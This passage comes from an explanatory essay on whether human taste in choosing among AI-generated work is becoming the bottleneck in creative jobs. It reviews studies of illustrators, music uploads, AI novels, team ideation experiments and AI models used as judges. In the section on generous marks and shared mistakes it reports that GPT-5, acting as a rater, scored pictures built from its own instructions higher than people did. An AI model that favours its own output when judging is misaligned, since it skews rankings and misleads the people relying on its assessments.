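Illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga-style art, also uploaded less. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that those who drew characters from franchises with a heavy influx of AI images, such as Pokémon, reduced their uploads the most. The more exposed illustrators also began to avoid tags common on AI images and to draw from a wider range of franchises. They seem to have used their judgement about what to make, as advocates of taste would advise,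 but they did so to escape competition.

Artists retreated and established book authors did not, possibly because novel readers follow authors by name, while someone who needs a picture of a petrol pump doesn't care who took it. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it can't be the full one, because illustrators on Pixiv have followers too.

### Uploads and listening

In music, the gap between what people upload and what others play is wider still. The French streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34 per cent of all new uploads. These tracks accounted for about 0.5 per cent of plays, and Deezer judged up to 70 per cent of those plays to be fraudulent, made by bots to collect royalties. Genuine listening to these tracks could therefore have been as low as 0.15 per cent of all plays.

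Comparing 34 per cent with 0.5 per cent makes AI music look less popular than it was, because the first figure covers one day's new tracks and the second covers plays of everything on the service, including older music. Most new songs by people get few plays too. A fair comparison would follow plays of AI and human tracks uploaded in the same week.

### What can usage reveal about artistic quality?

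In the May version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever leads people to buy a book. That is sensible for calculating consumer surplus, because a reader who enjoys a formulaic thriller benefits as much as one who enjoys a prize-winning novel. But it's a poor definition of artistic merit, and they acknowledge that commercial success and cultural importance differ.

Prejudice against an AI label probably explains little of the gap in ratings, because Amazon asks authors to tell it about AI-generated text but doesn't pass this on to customers. That gives usage data an advantage over the reactions people give when they know a machine was involved, though readers may still guess from the cover or the first page. Star ratings are closer to an opinion of the work itself than usage data are, but they come only from people who chose the book, and fans of a genre may forgive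 faults that other readers wouldn't.

Chakrabarty and colleagues give a rough idea of how far sales and literary esteem can diverge. They measured how much of each book consisted of expressions that appeared in a few earlier books but not in a huge sample of the internet. One example was a question that "circled his mind like a vulture". These phrases made up about 42 per cent of the text in bestselling AI novels, 37 per cent in bestselling self-published novels written without AI, and 19 per cent in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. Among the AI bestsellers, books with more of these phrases earned more.

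In how often they reused phrases, the best-selling self-published books were quite different from the books that prize juries honoured, and the AI books with the highest revenue differed even more. But phrase reuse is only one feature of prose, and a low score doesn't make a novel good. Prize jurors also share a similar schooling, which Bourdieu would say shapes their taste.

When Reimers and Waldfogel collected their data, about half of the titles in their sample had no ratings. Some of those books may have had readers who didn't rate them, and many are probably as bad as critics of AI books assume. A few could be excellent, but the sales and ratings data wouldn't show which ones.

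## How well do people choose among AI-generated options?

People who call taste the bottleneck assume that choosing among AI outputs gives better results than picking at random. In the Procter & Gamble workshop, employees with AI usually missed the best of their five ideas, but they picked it 37 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

### The same tool, fifteen minutes later

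The experiment by Huang and colleagues bears most directly on screening. In February and March 2026, they put 444 students at a Chinese university into 148 teams of three. Each team had to combine two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar, into one or more creative and feasible products. Teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on a final review.

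Each team could use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on one of five schedules. Members queried it privately, and teammates saw an answer only if the member who received it shared it in the team chat. Four expert raters scored every proposal on a scale of roughly 1 to 7, without knowing which schedule the team had followed. Originality counted for most of the score.

| When the team had AI | Ideas in the pool after the search | Proposals submitted | Average score |
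|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.39 |
| Search stage | 19.8 | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| Search stage, with a warning | 13.6 | 2.2 | 4.71 |
| Selection stage | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.87 |

Giving teams their 15 minutes of AI access during selection instead of search lowered their score by 0.36 points, or 0.62 standard deviations. Both groups asked the model roughly the same number of questions. Teams with late access submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without AI, but the proposals were not reliably better. Teams with access throughout did as well as those with early access, so AI did no harm during selection if a team had already used it to search. The warning under every answer told teams to treat AI output only as a starting point. It cut the share of submitted text that closely matched the AI's from 65 to 47 per cent but did not reliably change the score.

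Teams with early access collected about 20 ideas, nearly all of them from the AI, and cut them down to fewer than three proposals. Teams with late access reached the selection stage with about four ideas and went back to searching, using 29 per cent of their queries in that stage to ask for new options, compared with 11 per cent for teams that had AI throughout. Only 5 per cent of the text they submitted matched anything from before the selection stage. Nearly a tenth of the suggestions they got from the AI went into the submission without appearing in the team chat, so the team as a whole had little chance to compare them with anything else.

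### Why unscreened ideas drag down the rest

Huang and colleagues' model treats the benefit of choosing from a larger pool separately from the drawback of adding ideas afterwards. Suppose a team can identify its two best ideas perfectly and keeps only those. The best two of four average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of twenty average 1.64. The difference, 0.98, is the screening premium.

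Now suppose a team with late access keeps the best two of its four ideas and adds two from the AI without comparing them with the others. The added ideas can be expected to be of average quality, so the four proposals average only 0.33. Huang and colleagues call this loss dilution. The team also dilutes its effort, because it has to develop four proposals instead of two in 15 minutes, although the AI can partly make up for this by helping with the details.

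They estimate that choosing from 20 options instead of 4 should add 0.46 points to a team's score, close to the 0.49 that early access added compared with no AI. But the estimate assumes that teams always pick the best option. If their impressions correlated with quality at r = 0.6, the larger pool would add only about 0.28 points, and something else, such as better ideas from the AI, would have to explain the rest of the gain from early access. Proposals from before the selection stage had survived a screen but scored no higher than later ones, which suggests that teams chose poorly.

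The experiment supports considering many ideas and screening them strictly, since teams with early access to AI saw many ideas and submitted few. The evidence for considering many ideas is stronger, because Huang and colleagues randomised when teams had AI but not how strictly they screened. Each extra proposal in a submission was associated with a score 0.18 points lower, but this may be because struggling teams submitted more.

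The model's instructions also differed by stage. They were to supply as many ideas as possible during the search and to help refine them during selection, so they may explain some of the effect of timing. The difference between early and late access remains statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that Huang and colleagues planned in advance, but not after the two strictest corrections they report.

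### When a longer list looks better

The scores in the table are averages across a team's proposals. If the raters had added just 0.1 points for every proposal, late access would have reliably beaten working without AI. With 0.46 points per proposal, early access would have lost its advantage over late access. A firm that rewards staff for the number of ideas they submit would therefore consider late access a success. The students had a similar incentive, because the instructions said that quantity would count a little.

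A client who wants only one product might not mind a list padded with weaker proposals, but would then have to pick the best of three or four, a choice the team didn't make. The best proposal from a team with late access to AI scored 0.43 points higher than the best from a team without AI. The best from a team with early access scored only 0.22 points higher still, a difference that could be due to chance.

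Huang and colleagues also had ten language models from five families score the proposals. Like the experts, the models rated teams with AI above teams without it, but their scores showed no difference between early and late access. The models deducted only about a third as much as the experts for each extra proposal. That explains part of the disagreement, but it was mostly because the models' scores didn't reflect the lower originality and poorer fit that the experts saw in proposals from teams with late access.

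### Safe choices

Huang and colleagues did not directly test whether each team picked the best ideas in its pool, but psychologists have studied this question in brainstorming for years. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, believed that producing more ideas would yield more good ones, and that people would then choose better ideas. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, cites two studies in which the number of ideas correlated with the number of good ones at 0.69 and 0.82. This supports Osborn's first belief, although longer lists tend to contain more ideas of every kind. But according to Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, earlier research had found no relation between how many ideas people produced and how good their selected ideas were.

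In another set of experiments, Rietzschel and colleagues traced the poor choices to a strong preference for feasible and desirable ideas over original ones. Having people rate the ideas' quality did not help. Telling them to select creative or original ideas made their choices more original, but the chosen ideas were less effective and people were less satisfied with them.

This preference can sacrifice more originality when the pool is larger. Suppose originality and feasibility correlate at −0.5, and a designer judges feasibility perfectly but ignores originality. On average, her favourite of ten ideas will be 0.77 standard deviations less original than the pool as a whole, and her favourite of a hundred will be 1.25 less original. Her choices still improve overall if the two qualities count equally, because the gain in feasibility is twice the loss in originality. But she ends up with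 a safer idea, and may conclude that the AI tool is unoriginal.

If a simple instruction leads people to choose more original options, they must be able to recognise originality to some extent. Before the instruction, they lacked a reason to look for it. Giving them that reason is part of creative direction, and it may take less talent than the advocates of taste suppose.

Uncertainty makes people more cautious. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* describes a 2011 study by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues, in which people spoke well of creativity, but a hidden bias against it made it harder for them to recognise a creative idea when they felt unsure. People who choose for pleasure show a similar pattern. Youngblood and colleagues studied 130,882 chains of images from Artbreeder, a site where users remix each other's AI pictures, and found that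 users preferred to build on simpler and less novel images, even though the more novel ones led to more popular remixes.

Thinking harder may not help people choose better ideas. In experiments reported by the University of Groningen (2020), some participants chose ideas by intuition and others by deliberation. Those who used intuition picked ideas that were more creative and original than the pool's average, while those who deliberated did not reliably do better than chance. This is in some tension with Hume's warning about hurry. But the intuitive choices were no more useful than the others, and deliberation may give people time to think of practical objections.

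### Makers and managers

Audience response to new work is especially hard to predict. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to predict how audiences would respond to new acts, then compared their predictions with the responses of 13,248 audience members. According to Lee (2016), each professional watched ten videos and predicted how much people would like, share and financially support each act.

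Creators overrated their own acts but judged other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, because managers tended to undervalue anything unconventional. Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016) adds that managers did no better than ordinary observers with no circus background. Most of the managers had once been creators, so Berg suspects the job changed how they judged. Creators come up with possibilities before evaluating them, whereas managers go straight to evaluation and rely on what has worked before.

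Berg tested this explanation in a laboratory. He randomly assigned people either to invent products or to write criteria for judging products, then had everyone rank the same four ideas. The inventors were more likely to put the best idea first. However, Berg chose a set where the best idea was also highly novel, so anything that made people like novelty more would have improved their ranking. In the circus, by contrast, some novel acts were hits and others did poorly.

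A designer who used to draw logos and now only chooses among AI-generated ones has moved from the creator's job to something like the manager's. If Berg is right, she may become worse at spotting unusual logos that would succeed. Managers who still did some creating forecast more accurately than those who only managed, which suggests that she should keep drawing. But Berg did not study people who work with AI, and it is also unclear whether a designer would overrate a logo she had prompted, as the circus performers overrated their own acts.

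In a later study by Berg, people's most promising early idea tended to be the one they ranked second, ZME Science reports. Their first choice was best when they had little time to work on their ideas, but with more time their second choice tended to turn out better. A designer who keeps one logo and immediately deletes the other 99 may therefore be deleting the one with more potential.

### Polish, long lists and second-hand reasons

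*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) connects many of these faults to the spread of AI. It studies human bottlenecks, limits on innovation that come from how people think and work together. AI eases some of these limits and tightens others. In brainstorming, for example, people will tell a chatbot ideas that they would keep to themselves in a meeting. But the fear of looking foolish returns during selection if they have to defend those ideas in front of senior colleagues.

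AI also makes weak ideas harder to spot, because it writes fluently and people mistake ease of reading for merit. De Freitas and colleagues suggest hiding who or what wrote each idea and putting all the ideas in a common format before anyone scores them. This should work for product concepts, though fluency may matter less there than they fear, since Terwiesch and colleagues found that rewriting students' ideas in GPT-4's style barely changed how much people wanted to buy the products. A common format makes little sense for a story or a logo, because the wording or the drawing is part of what the judge has to assess.

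Long lists are a harder problem to fix. Assessing an unfamiliar idea takes more effort than assessing a familiar one, so tired people fall back on shortcuts. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Criscuolo and colleagues, in which evaluators with a heavy load were less likely to favour highly novel ideas. AI adds to the load by producing more options, so an unconventional logo is less likely to be well received if it is the hundredth a designer sees than if it is the tenth, unless the designer has taken a break.

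Sorting the options in advance can help people choose. Kireyev and colleagues, whose work De Freitas and colleagues describe, used data from 153 idea contests with more than 74,000 entries. They combined past expert ratings with ratings from a language model to predict which entries the sponsors would choose as finalists. A reader working down their list could find all the finalists after reading 28.4 per cent fewer entries than in a list sorted by the experts' average score. Most of the saving came from weighting the human ratings better, not from the language model. Because success was measured against the sponsors' choices, the method would reproduce any mistakes they made.

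Panels that work together for years develop a shared idea of what looks promising, and new members absorb it. A model that learns from the panel's past decisions picks up the same preferences and applies them to every submission. De Freitas and colleagues suggest training such models on sales or other results instead. Ideas the panel rejected have no results to learn from, so for these they suggest having AI write the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it.

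Explanations from AI can mislead people too. In a field experiment by Lane and colleagues, some evaluators received pass or fail recommendations from AI, either alone or with a written explanation. Those who saw only the recommendation made better decisions than evaluators without AI. Adding an explanation made evaluators more likely to accept a recommendation to reject, but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They also looked less closely at the submissions, and the effect was strongest for borderline cases.

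The order in which people judge criteria also affects which options they choose. According to De Freitas and colleagues, Grumbach and colleagues found that judging feasibility before novelty led to selections that were more innovative on average but varied less. Judging novelty first had the opposite effect. A bank that needs a dependable logo would want to judge feasibility first, while an investor looking for one big success might prefer to start with novelty.

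### How much do experts agree?

If taste is a skill, skilled people should agree to some extent. Huang and colleagues' four raters agreed modestly. On a scale where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no agreement beyond chance, the agreement figure for proposals was 0.17 for one rater and 0.44 for the average of all four. Some of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. The harshest rater gave an average score of 3.05 and the most generous gave 5.36, but raters who differ in strictness can still prefer the same proposals. The correlation between any two raters' scores for whole teams was between 0.35 and 0.55.

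These correlations allow a rough estimate of how well a single expert judges quality. Suppose two experts agree only because both respond to the same underlying quality, and their errors are unrelated. If their ratings correlate at about 0.46, each expert's ratings correlate with that quality at about 0.68, the square root of 0.46. The average rating of four such experts would correlate with it at about 0.88. Choosing from twenty options, one expert would gain about 1.3 standard deviations of quality over a random pick, and the panel of four about 1.6. Asking three more experts is therefore a fairly easy way to improve a choice, if they don't discuss the options first.

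The real figures for a single proposal are probably lower, because averaging over a team's proposals removes some noise and because experts with the same training may make the same errors. The result can also depend on the kind of expert. The two raters from industry put the benefit of early AI access over no AI at 0.78 points, while the two doctoral researchers put it at 0.20, which could be due to chance.

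Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2024) report in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* that novices and experts judge creative work differently, and take this as a sign that knowledge of the field matters. But according to the Association for Psychological Science, Berg concludes from the circus study that as people learn more about their field, their ability to forecast the success of new ideas probably declines or at best stays the same.

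Both findings can be right if experts and audiences apply different standards. An experienced typographer may see that the letters in a bank's logo are badly spaced and still be wrong about whether customers will like it. A studio that wants to attract those customers may do better to show them a few drafts than to rely on the typographer. It is hard to say which group judges more accurately in general. *A Systematic Review of Creativity Evaluation and Creativity Selection Measurement Tasks* found that researchers use many different tests of how well people evaluate and select ideas, with no common standard.

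### Does a good judge make better work?

After choosing an option, a designer usually has to improve it. *Evaluating AI's Ideas*, a 2025 paper by DiStefano and colleagues, tested whether people who judge AI ideas well also use them well. In the study, 99 engineering students and 212 psychology students proposed a solution to a design problem, evaluated ideas that GPT-3.5 had generated earlier, and then revised their own solutions. Engineering students produced more original and effective solutions, but both groups improved by similar amounts. Knowledge of the field and the ability to generate ideas predicted the quality of the result.

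In a study that Youngblood and colleagues discuss in their review, students' accuracy in judging an AI's ideas predicted nothing about their revisions. This suggests that a person can recognise a good idea without being able to use it, so taste may not be a single skill. But Youngblood and colleagues point out that the study measured revision, not selection. The students did not have to choose one AI idea and keep it. A designer choosing among finished logos might still benefit from judging them accurately, even if that ability doesn't help her redraw one.

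Few studies compare having AI generate options and a person evaluate them with other ways of dividing the work. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of creativity research, recommends no particular division because none of the collaboration studies it discusses directly tested this one against the alternatives. *The paradox of creativity in generative AI* also leaves open whether people can reliably pick the most creative of an AI's ideas.

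Youngblood and colleagues also describe a collaborative coding experiment that comes closer to a direct test. People and AI models took turns improving a piece of software, with a person or an AI in each of two roles, writing the instructions and choosing which version to keep. Replacing the human selector with an AI did not make the results worse, as long as a human still wrote the instructions.

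## Can AI do the judging too?

Suppose a model could cut the designer's hundred logos to three in a few seconds, choosing as well as she would. She would then spend 15 minutes reviewing three logos instead of more than eight hours reviewing a hundred, and finishing would become the slowest part of her work. The fourth step in the case for taste is that AI cannot screen well, which rules this out. There is now a fair amount of evidence against that step, though it comes mostly from science, software and prose, and hardly any of it from design.

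### How a model learns what people like

Most people find it easier to say which of two logos they prefer than to give either one a mark out of ten. Researchers therefore collect comparisons and work out scores from them. The standard method, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the probability that someone prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

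P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent.

Suppose 100 people compare logos A and B, and 75 choose A. By the formula, this puts A ahead of B by 1.10. Another 100 people compare B with C, and 60 choose B, which puts B ahead of C by 0.41. A is then about 1.5 ahead of C, so the formula predicts that 82 per cent of people would choose A over C, although nobody has compared them.

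A preference model is a neural network that calculates the score from the piece itself. It takes in a logo or a text and produces a number, and training adjusts the network until its numbers make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model can then score a logo that nobody has seen. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers also use such scores to train chatbots, by rewarding answers that score well. The same record of preferences can therefore shape both what an AI system makes and how it judges.

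### Whose taste ends up in the score?

A score fitted to many people's choices tends to favour whatever most of them like. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose a wheat sheaf over a loaf drawn as a submarine for a bakery's logo. The sheaf scores 0.41 higher, and the formula correctly predicts a 60–40 split. But a model that recommends the higher-scoring logo will recommend the sheaf every time. Each choice also counts equally, even if the 40 loved the submarine and the 60 hardly cared.

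Training a model on one expert's choices changes the answer. If she picks logos like the submarine nine times out of ten, the model puts the submarine 2.2 ahead. Her choices would barely have moved the score if the model had been trained on a hundred people. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic judge of business ideas should follow the experts' consensus or model each expert separately.

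A model of one designer's taste needs many examples of her choices and will copy her mistakes. The data may be easier to collect than it sounds, because when she picks one logo out of a hundred, she has in effect made 99 comparisons. Fifty such jobs would yield 4,950 comparisons, though only fifty winning logos.

In fiction, the verdict on AI writing can depend on who judges it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words by writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and by three AI models, all in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The judges were 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers, who compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained readers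 judged the AI passage better written about a quarter of the time, while the general readers chose it about 57 per cent of the time (both figures follow from the paper's odds ratios). A score fitted to the general readers' choices would reward prose that the trained readers reject.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. Trained readers now preferred the AI's writing 58 per cent of the time, and general readers 70 per cent. A commercial AI detector flagged only 3 per cent of the new AI passages, compared with 97 per cent of the earlier ones. The median cost per author was $81.

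This experiment tested AI's writing rather than its judgment, but it is evidence that AI can meet a demanding standard. The generic voice that trained readers disliked seems to come largely from how developers train and prompt the models, since more training on a single author mostly removed it. But the test was narrow. The passages were short, the human writers were imitating someone else's voice instead of using their own, and authors such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood had set the standard over their careers.

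### Learning from what a field has approved

Academic journals provide a long record of what experts accepted. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) turned published articles into short research pitches, removing the methods, results, authors and journal. A judge had to say which of four tiers of journal had published the original article. They fine-tuned models on a few thousand earlier pitches from each of eight fields and tested them on new ones.

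In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven general AI models, on average | 31.1% |
| One expert, on average | 36.2% |
| Best general AI model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Experts' majority vote, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

The best fine-tuned model's scores across the eight fields ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. Fine-tuning the smallest commercial model cost about $10 a field. The models' confidence also helped predict their accuracy, and the tenth of their answers in which they had most confidence were 94.6 per cent correct on average. The experts' confidence, career stage and familiarity with the topic did not predict their accuracy.

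The result makes the models look somewhat better than they are. They had trained on 4,479 management pitches labelled with the right answer, and the experts had no such practice. The experts also agreed moderately well about which pitches were better than others, but hardly at all about where one tier ended and the next began. They may have lost more because they drew the lines in different places than because they judged the pitches poorly. A journal's decision also depends partly on methods and results, which the pitches left out, and on fashion and prestige. Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a stand-in for quality and warn that their models may inherit the journals' bias against novel work.

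The general models' poor results in grading pitches also understate their ability to compare them. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of pitches in a single tier. But when three general models and an older one, GPT-4.1, had to choose the better of two pitches, they were right 74 to 79 per cent of the time. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84 per cent of the time. A designer screening logos needs to rank them, not grade them, so general models may be more useful to her than the table suggests.

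Tong and colleagues tested comparisons on a larger scale. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, but GPT-5.4 reached 81.6 per cent without it. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage, because the papers dated from 2024 or earlier and its own training data could have included both the papers and signs of their reputations. Citations also measure attention more than merit, and Gong and colleagues object that citations depend on where a paper appeared and whom its authors know.

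The two studies differ on whether learned taste carries over to other subjects. Gong and colleagues' management models averaged only 32 to 38 per cent when they judged the other seven fields, which fits Hume's view that practice trains judgement in one art. But Tong and colleagues report that their models' judgement extended to fields outside their training. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Tong and colleagues' models only had to pick the more cited of two papers, while the management models had to place each pitch in one of four tiers, and the boundaries between tiers may differ by field.

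### A mediocre judge who never gets tired

AI can move the bottleneck without matching a good designer's judgment, because a model can look at 10,000 logos in a day, while a person has time for about 96.

Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, a chooser whose impressions correlate with true quality at r = 0.6 picks the better of two random options about 70 per cent of the time. The general models' results in the management test suggest an r of very roughly 0.6, after allowing for pairs that were easier than random ones because the two pitches always came from different tiers. If a model judged logos equally well, its favourite among 10,000 would be 2.31 standard deviations above average. A designer with time to see 96 logos would reach 2.24 if she had an outstanding eye (r = 0.9) and 1.49 if she had a more ordinary one (r = 0.6).

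The ordinary designer can still improve the result. If she picks from the model's best 96 and her errors are unrelated to the model's, her pick averages about 2.7. An AI judge could therefore make a person's judgement more productive, but most of that extra gain disappears if she has the same blind spots as the model.

The estimate favors AI in two ways. It assumes 10,000 unrelated logos, whereas AI logos often share a concept, and it treats the model's errors as random. A model that consistently overrates glossy gradients would pick the glossiest logo in the pool, and a larger pool would make that problem worse.

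### Advising, reviewing and choosing

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the field experiment described earlier, in which AI advice improved people's screening decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 entries to a global health competition. People still made the decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how the AI would have done alone. Lane and colleagues also saw signs that written explanations may lead people to reject unconventional entries with high potential.

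Removing bad ideas may be easier than finding the best one. *Can AI Help in Ideation?*, a 2023 study of 4,191 contest entries, found that a simple statistical model could screen out ideas that experts considered bad, although earlier theory-based models could not match the experts at choosing the best. Language models have not always added much to such methods. In the idea-contest study described earlier, Borah, Rhodes and Kireyev attribute only 3.8 per cent of the saving in effort to the language model.

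More recently, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 compared reviews of unpublished research papers and favoured those by Anthropic's Claude over those by paid experts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases, which matters because an AI judge might simply like AI prose. According to *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (Jones, 2026), one of the professors behind the study had hoped to prove the value of human reviews. The study shows that AI can write criticism that experienced editors find useful. It did not test publication decisions, and a reviewer can make good points and still be wrong about whether to accept a paper.

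The collaborative coding experiment in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tests choosing separately from instructing. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal by telling GPT-5 what to draw in code. In each of 15 rounds, a selector kept either the new version or the previous one, and an instructor wrote directions for improving it. Separate raters then judged how closely the results resembled the original picture. The table gives their average ratings for the last three rounds.

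| Who gave instructions | Who chose the version | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| Person | AI | 2.88 |
| Person | Nobody | 2.26 |
| AI | Person | 2.27 |
| AI | AI | About 1.7 |

When people gave the instructions, results got worse without a selector to reject bad versions. An AI selector did slightly better than a human one, though the difference could be due to chance. But when AI gave the instructions, a human selector made the results much better. Human judgement therefore mattered more in choosing when no person was steering the work, which is closer to the situation of a designer who types one sentence and gets a hundred logos.

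The selectors had a picture to compare each version with, much as Hume's wine tasters had a key at the bottom of the cask, but a designer has no finished logo to match. The study supports letting AI check the work once somebody has decided what the result should look like. It offers less evidence about whether AI can choose between two good logos with different aims.

### Generous marks and shared mistakes

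Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the finished pictures. Its ratings averaged 2.08 points higher than people's. People rated pictures from human-led sessions 0.68 points higher than those from AI-led sessions, but GPT-5 rated the two almost the same. In the early rounds, GPT-5 rated the AI-led pictures 0.34 points higher, although people's ratings showed no difference at the start. GPT-5 had drawn the pictures in both kinds of session, so it was favoring those made from its own instructions.

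If an AI judge scores every logo too high, it does no harm when a studio only wants the best one, because the ranking stays the same. But if the studio keeps every logo that scores above 7, the inflated scores can let weak ones through. A bias toward the AI's own work is worse because it changes the ranking. If a designer adds three of her own drawings to a pool of AI logos, a judge with this bias may rank hers too low.

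AI judges tend to agree with people when the differences are large. Huang and colleagues report that, in the experiment with student teams, the benefit of early AI access over no AI was 0.70 standard deviations when language models judged the work and 0.79 when human experts did, but the models did not detect the difference between early and late access. This may make them less useful to a designer, who can see the large differences herself and would like help with the small ones.

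A designer who knows an AI judge's faults could correct for them, but it is harder to correct for everyone using the same judge. Youngblood and colleagues point out that when many people rely on one model to propose and rank ideas, their choices become correlated. Suppose a hundred designers are each choosing a bakery logo from a varied pool that includes one wheat sheaf. They would pick a range of logos by their own taste, but if they all followed a model that rates wheat sheaves highest, every bakery would get a wheat sheaf. Better prompts can make the pools more varied, but a shared judge can remove that variety.

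Most of these weaknesses were found in older models, and Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5 when it both instructed and selected, though still worse than people. But more capable models don't always grade better. GPT-5.5, tested in May 2026, placed only 27.1 per cent of the management pitches in the right tier, below the average of the eleven models from March. More powerful models have come out since, and testing them on the same pitches would help show whether taste improves with general ability.

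### Will taste go the way of prompt engineering?

In *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, Philip Su (2026), who has worked with many software product managers, thinks the current talk of taste will soon look dated. He recalls that two years earlier, journalists had called prompt engineering, or wording instructions for AI, the profession of the future. Then the models got better at understanding ordinary requests. He says people had seen a real trend and assumed it would continue forever.

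The comparison with prompt engineering is fair as a warning, but it isn't evidence that the same thing will happen to taste. Prompt engineering faded because models became better at inferring what people wanted. Taste often involves deciding what to want, and a client who has no idea what her bakery should look like has few preferences for a model to infer.

Su's other argument is stronger. He grants that someone with Steve Jobs's taste would become more valuable, but doubts that many people have it. He says AI should be compared with the average professional, or even one well above average. The management study supports this, since its experts averaged 36.2 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25.

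Steve Francia, who created the programming tools Hugo and Cobra, takes the opposite view. In *Creativity in Negative Space* (2026), he argues that creative work begins when somebody notices something missing. He says a gap that nobody has named doesn't appear in the training data, so models don't learn to look for it. He accepts that models can produce combinations no one has tried, but says they can't tell which ones matter. In 2013, he tried every existing Go library for building command-line programs and felt that they were all wrong. He argues that a model trained on those libraries would have given him a tidier version of what he had rejected.

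His example is less clear-cut than he suggests. He wanted Hugo to use subcommands because git and other programs already did, so part of the answer already existed. Other programmers had probably complained about the same problems too. He added the conviction that this gap was worth months of work, and a model might well have ranked it below many others.

Huxiu's essay on taste similarly allows that AI can learn to recognise mature styles, but says that new work arrives before anyone has set criteria for judging it, and often looks unappealing at first. A model trained on past approval would then mark it down. The management study offers a small test of how quickly standards change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on articles from after June 2025, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same kind of model with recent training. The older model rated about 50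 per cent more pitches "exceptional" than it should have, because standards had risen. Some of the gap may be due to its smaller training set. It still beat the experts' majority vote, which suggests that ordinary taste changes slowly enough for a model to keep up with regular retraining. The study contains no case of a field changing its view of what makes work good.

Another objection is that some taste is too private to learn. 虎嗅网's *不用怕：AI学得会好品味，学不会坏品味* ("Don't Worry: AI Can Learn Good Taste, but Not Bad Taste", 2026) gives the example of camp, the knowing enjoyment of things in bad taste. The essay argues that AI can copy the approved signs of taste, such as a minimalist kettle, but has no personal history that would lead it to love something awful. It also predicts that these signs will no longer distinguish people once anyone can produce them. Bourdieu might have expected people to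 move on to new ones.

Moussa, an artist who works with code, struggles to instruct an AI agent because he chooses largely by the joy a piece gives him and can hardly put his reasons into words. But a preference model needs only his choices. In the management study, general models given experts' written criteria did far worse than models fine-tuned on examples, and asking GPT-5.5 to reason at length did not improve its results. A model may therefore be able to copy taste that a person can't explain, provided there are enough examples of their choices.

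Even if a model chose better than any designer, someone might still have to answer for the choice. Huxiu includes this in its definition of taste, as a willingness to take responsibility for what one keeps and drops. A bank that has just repainted 400 branches will want a person to explain why. But that person could sign off a logo that a model had picked, in which case the bank would be paying for accountability and not for an eye. (Audiences may also prefer human-made work for its own sake, which is a separate matter from who judges it best.)

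### Which of these claims could a test settle?

A trial could settle Su's claim that most people's taste is no better than AI's, at least for a given kind of work. Working designers, several current models and a random picker would each choose from the same pools of a hundred logos. Researchers would then show the intended customers every pick and a sample of the rejects, without saying who chose what. If the models matched the designers across many clients, the fourth step of the argument would fail for ordinary commercial logos. A few outstanding designers might still beat the models, and the trial would show how many.

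A test of new taste would take longer. Researchers could cut off a model's training data at a set date, ask the model and a panel of experts to choose among works that break with current fashion, and wait several years to see which ones last. Older examples, such as the Impressionists, would not do because the training data would already include their later success. Breakthroughs are also rare, so the test would need thousands of works to catch a few. Testing Francia's claim would also take years, as well as money to build what the models identify as missing.

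An agency could fairly easily test whether clients want a person to answer for a decision. It could offer the same AI-chosen logo with and without a named designer who takes responsibility for it, and compare what clients will pay.

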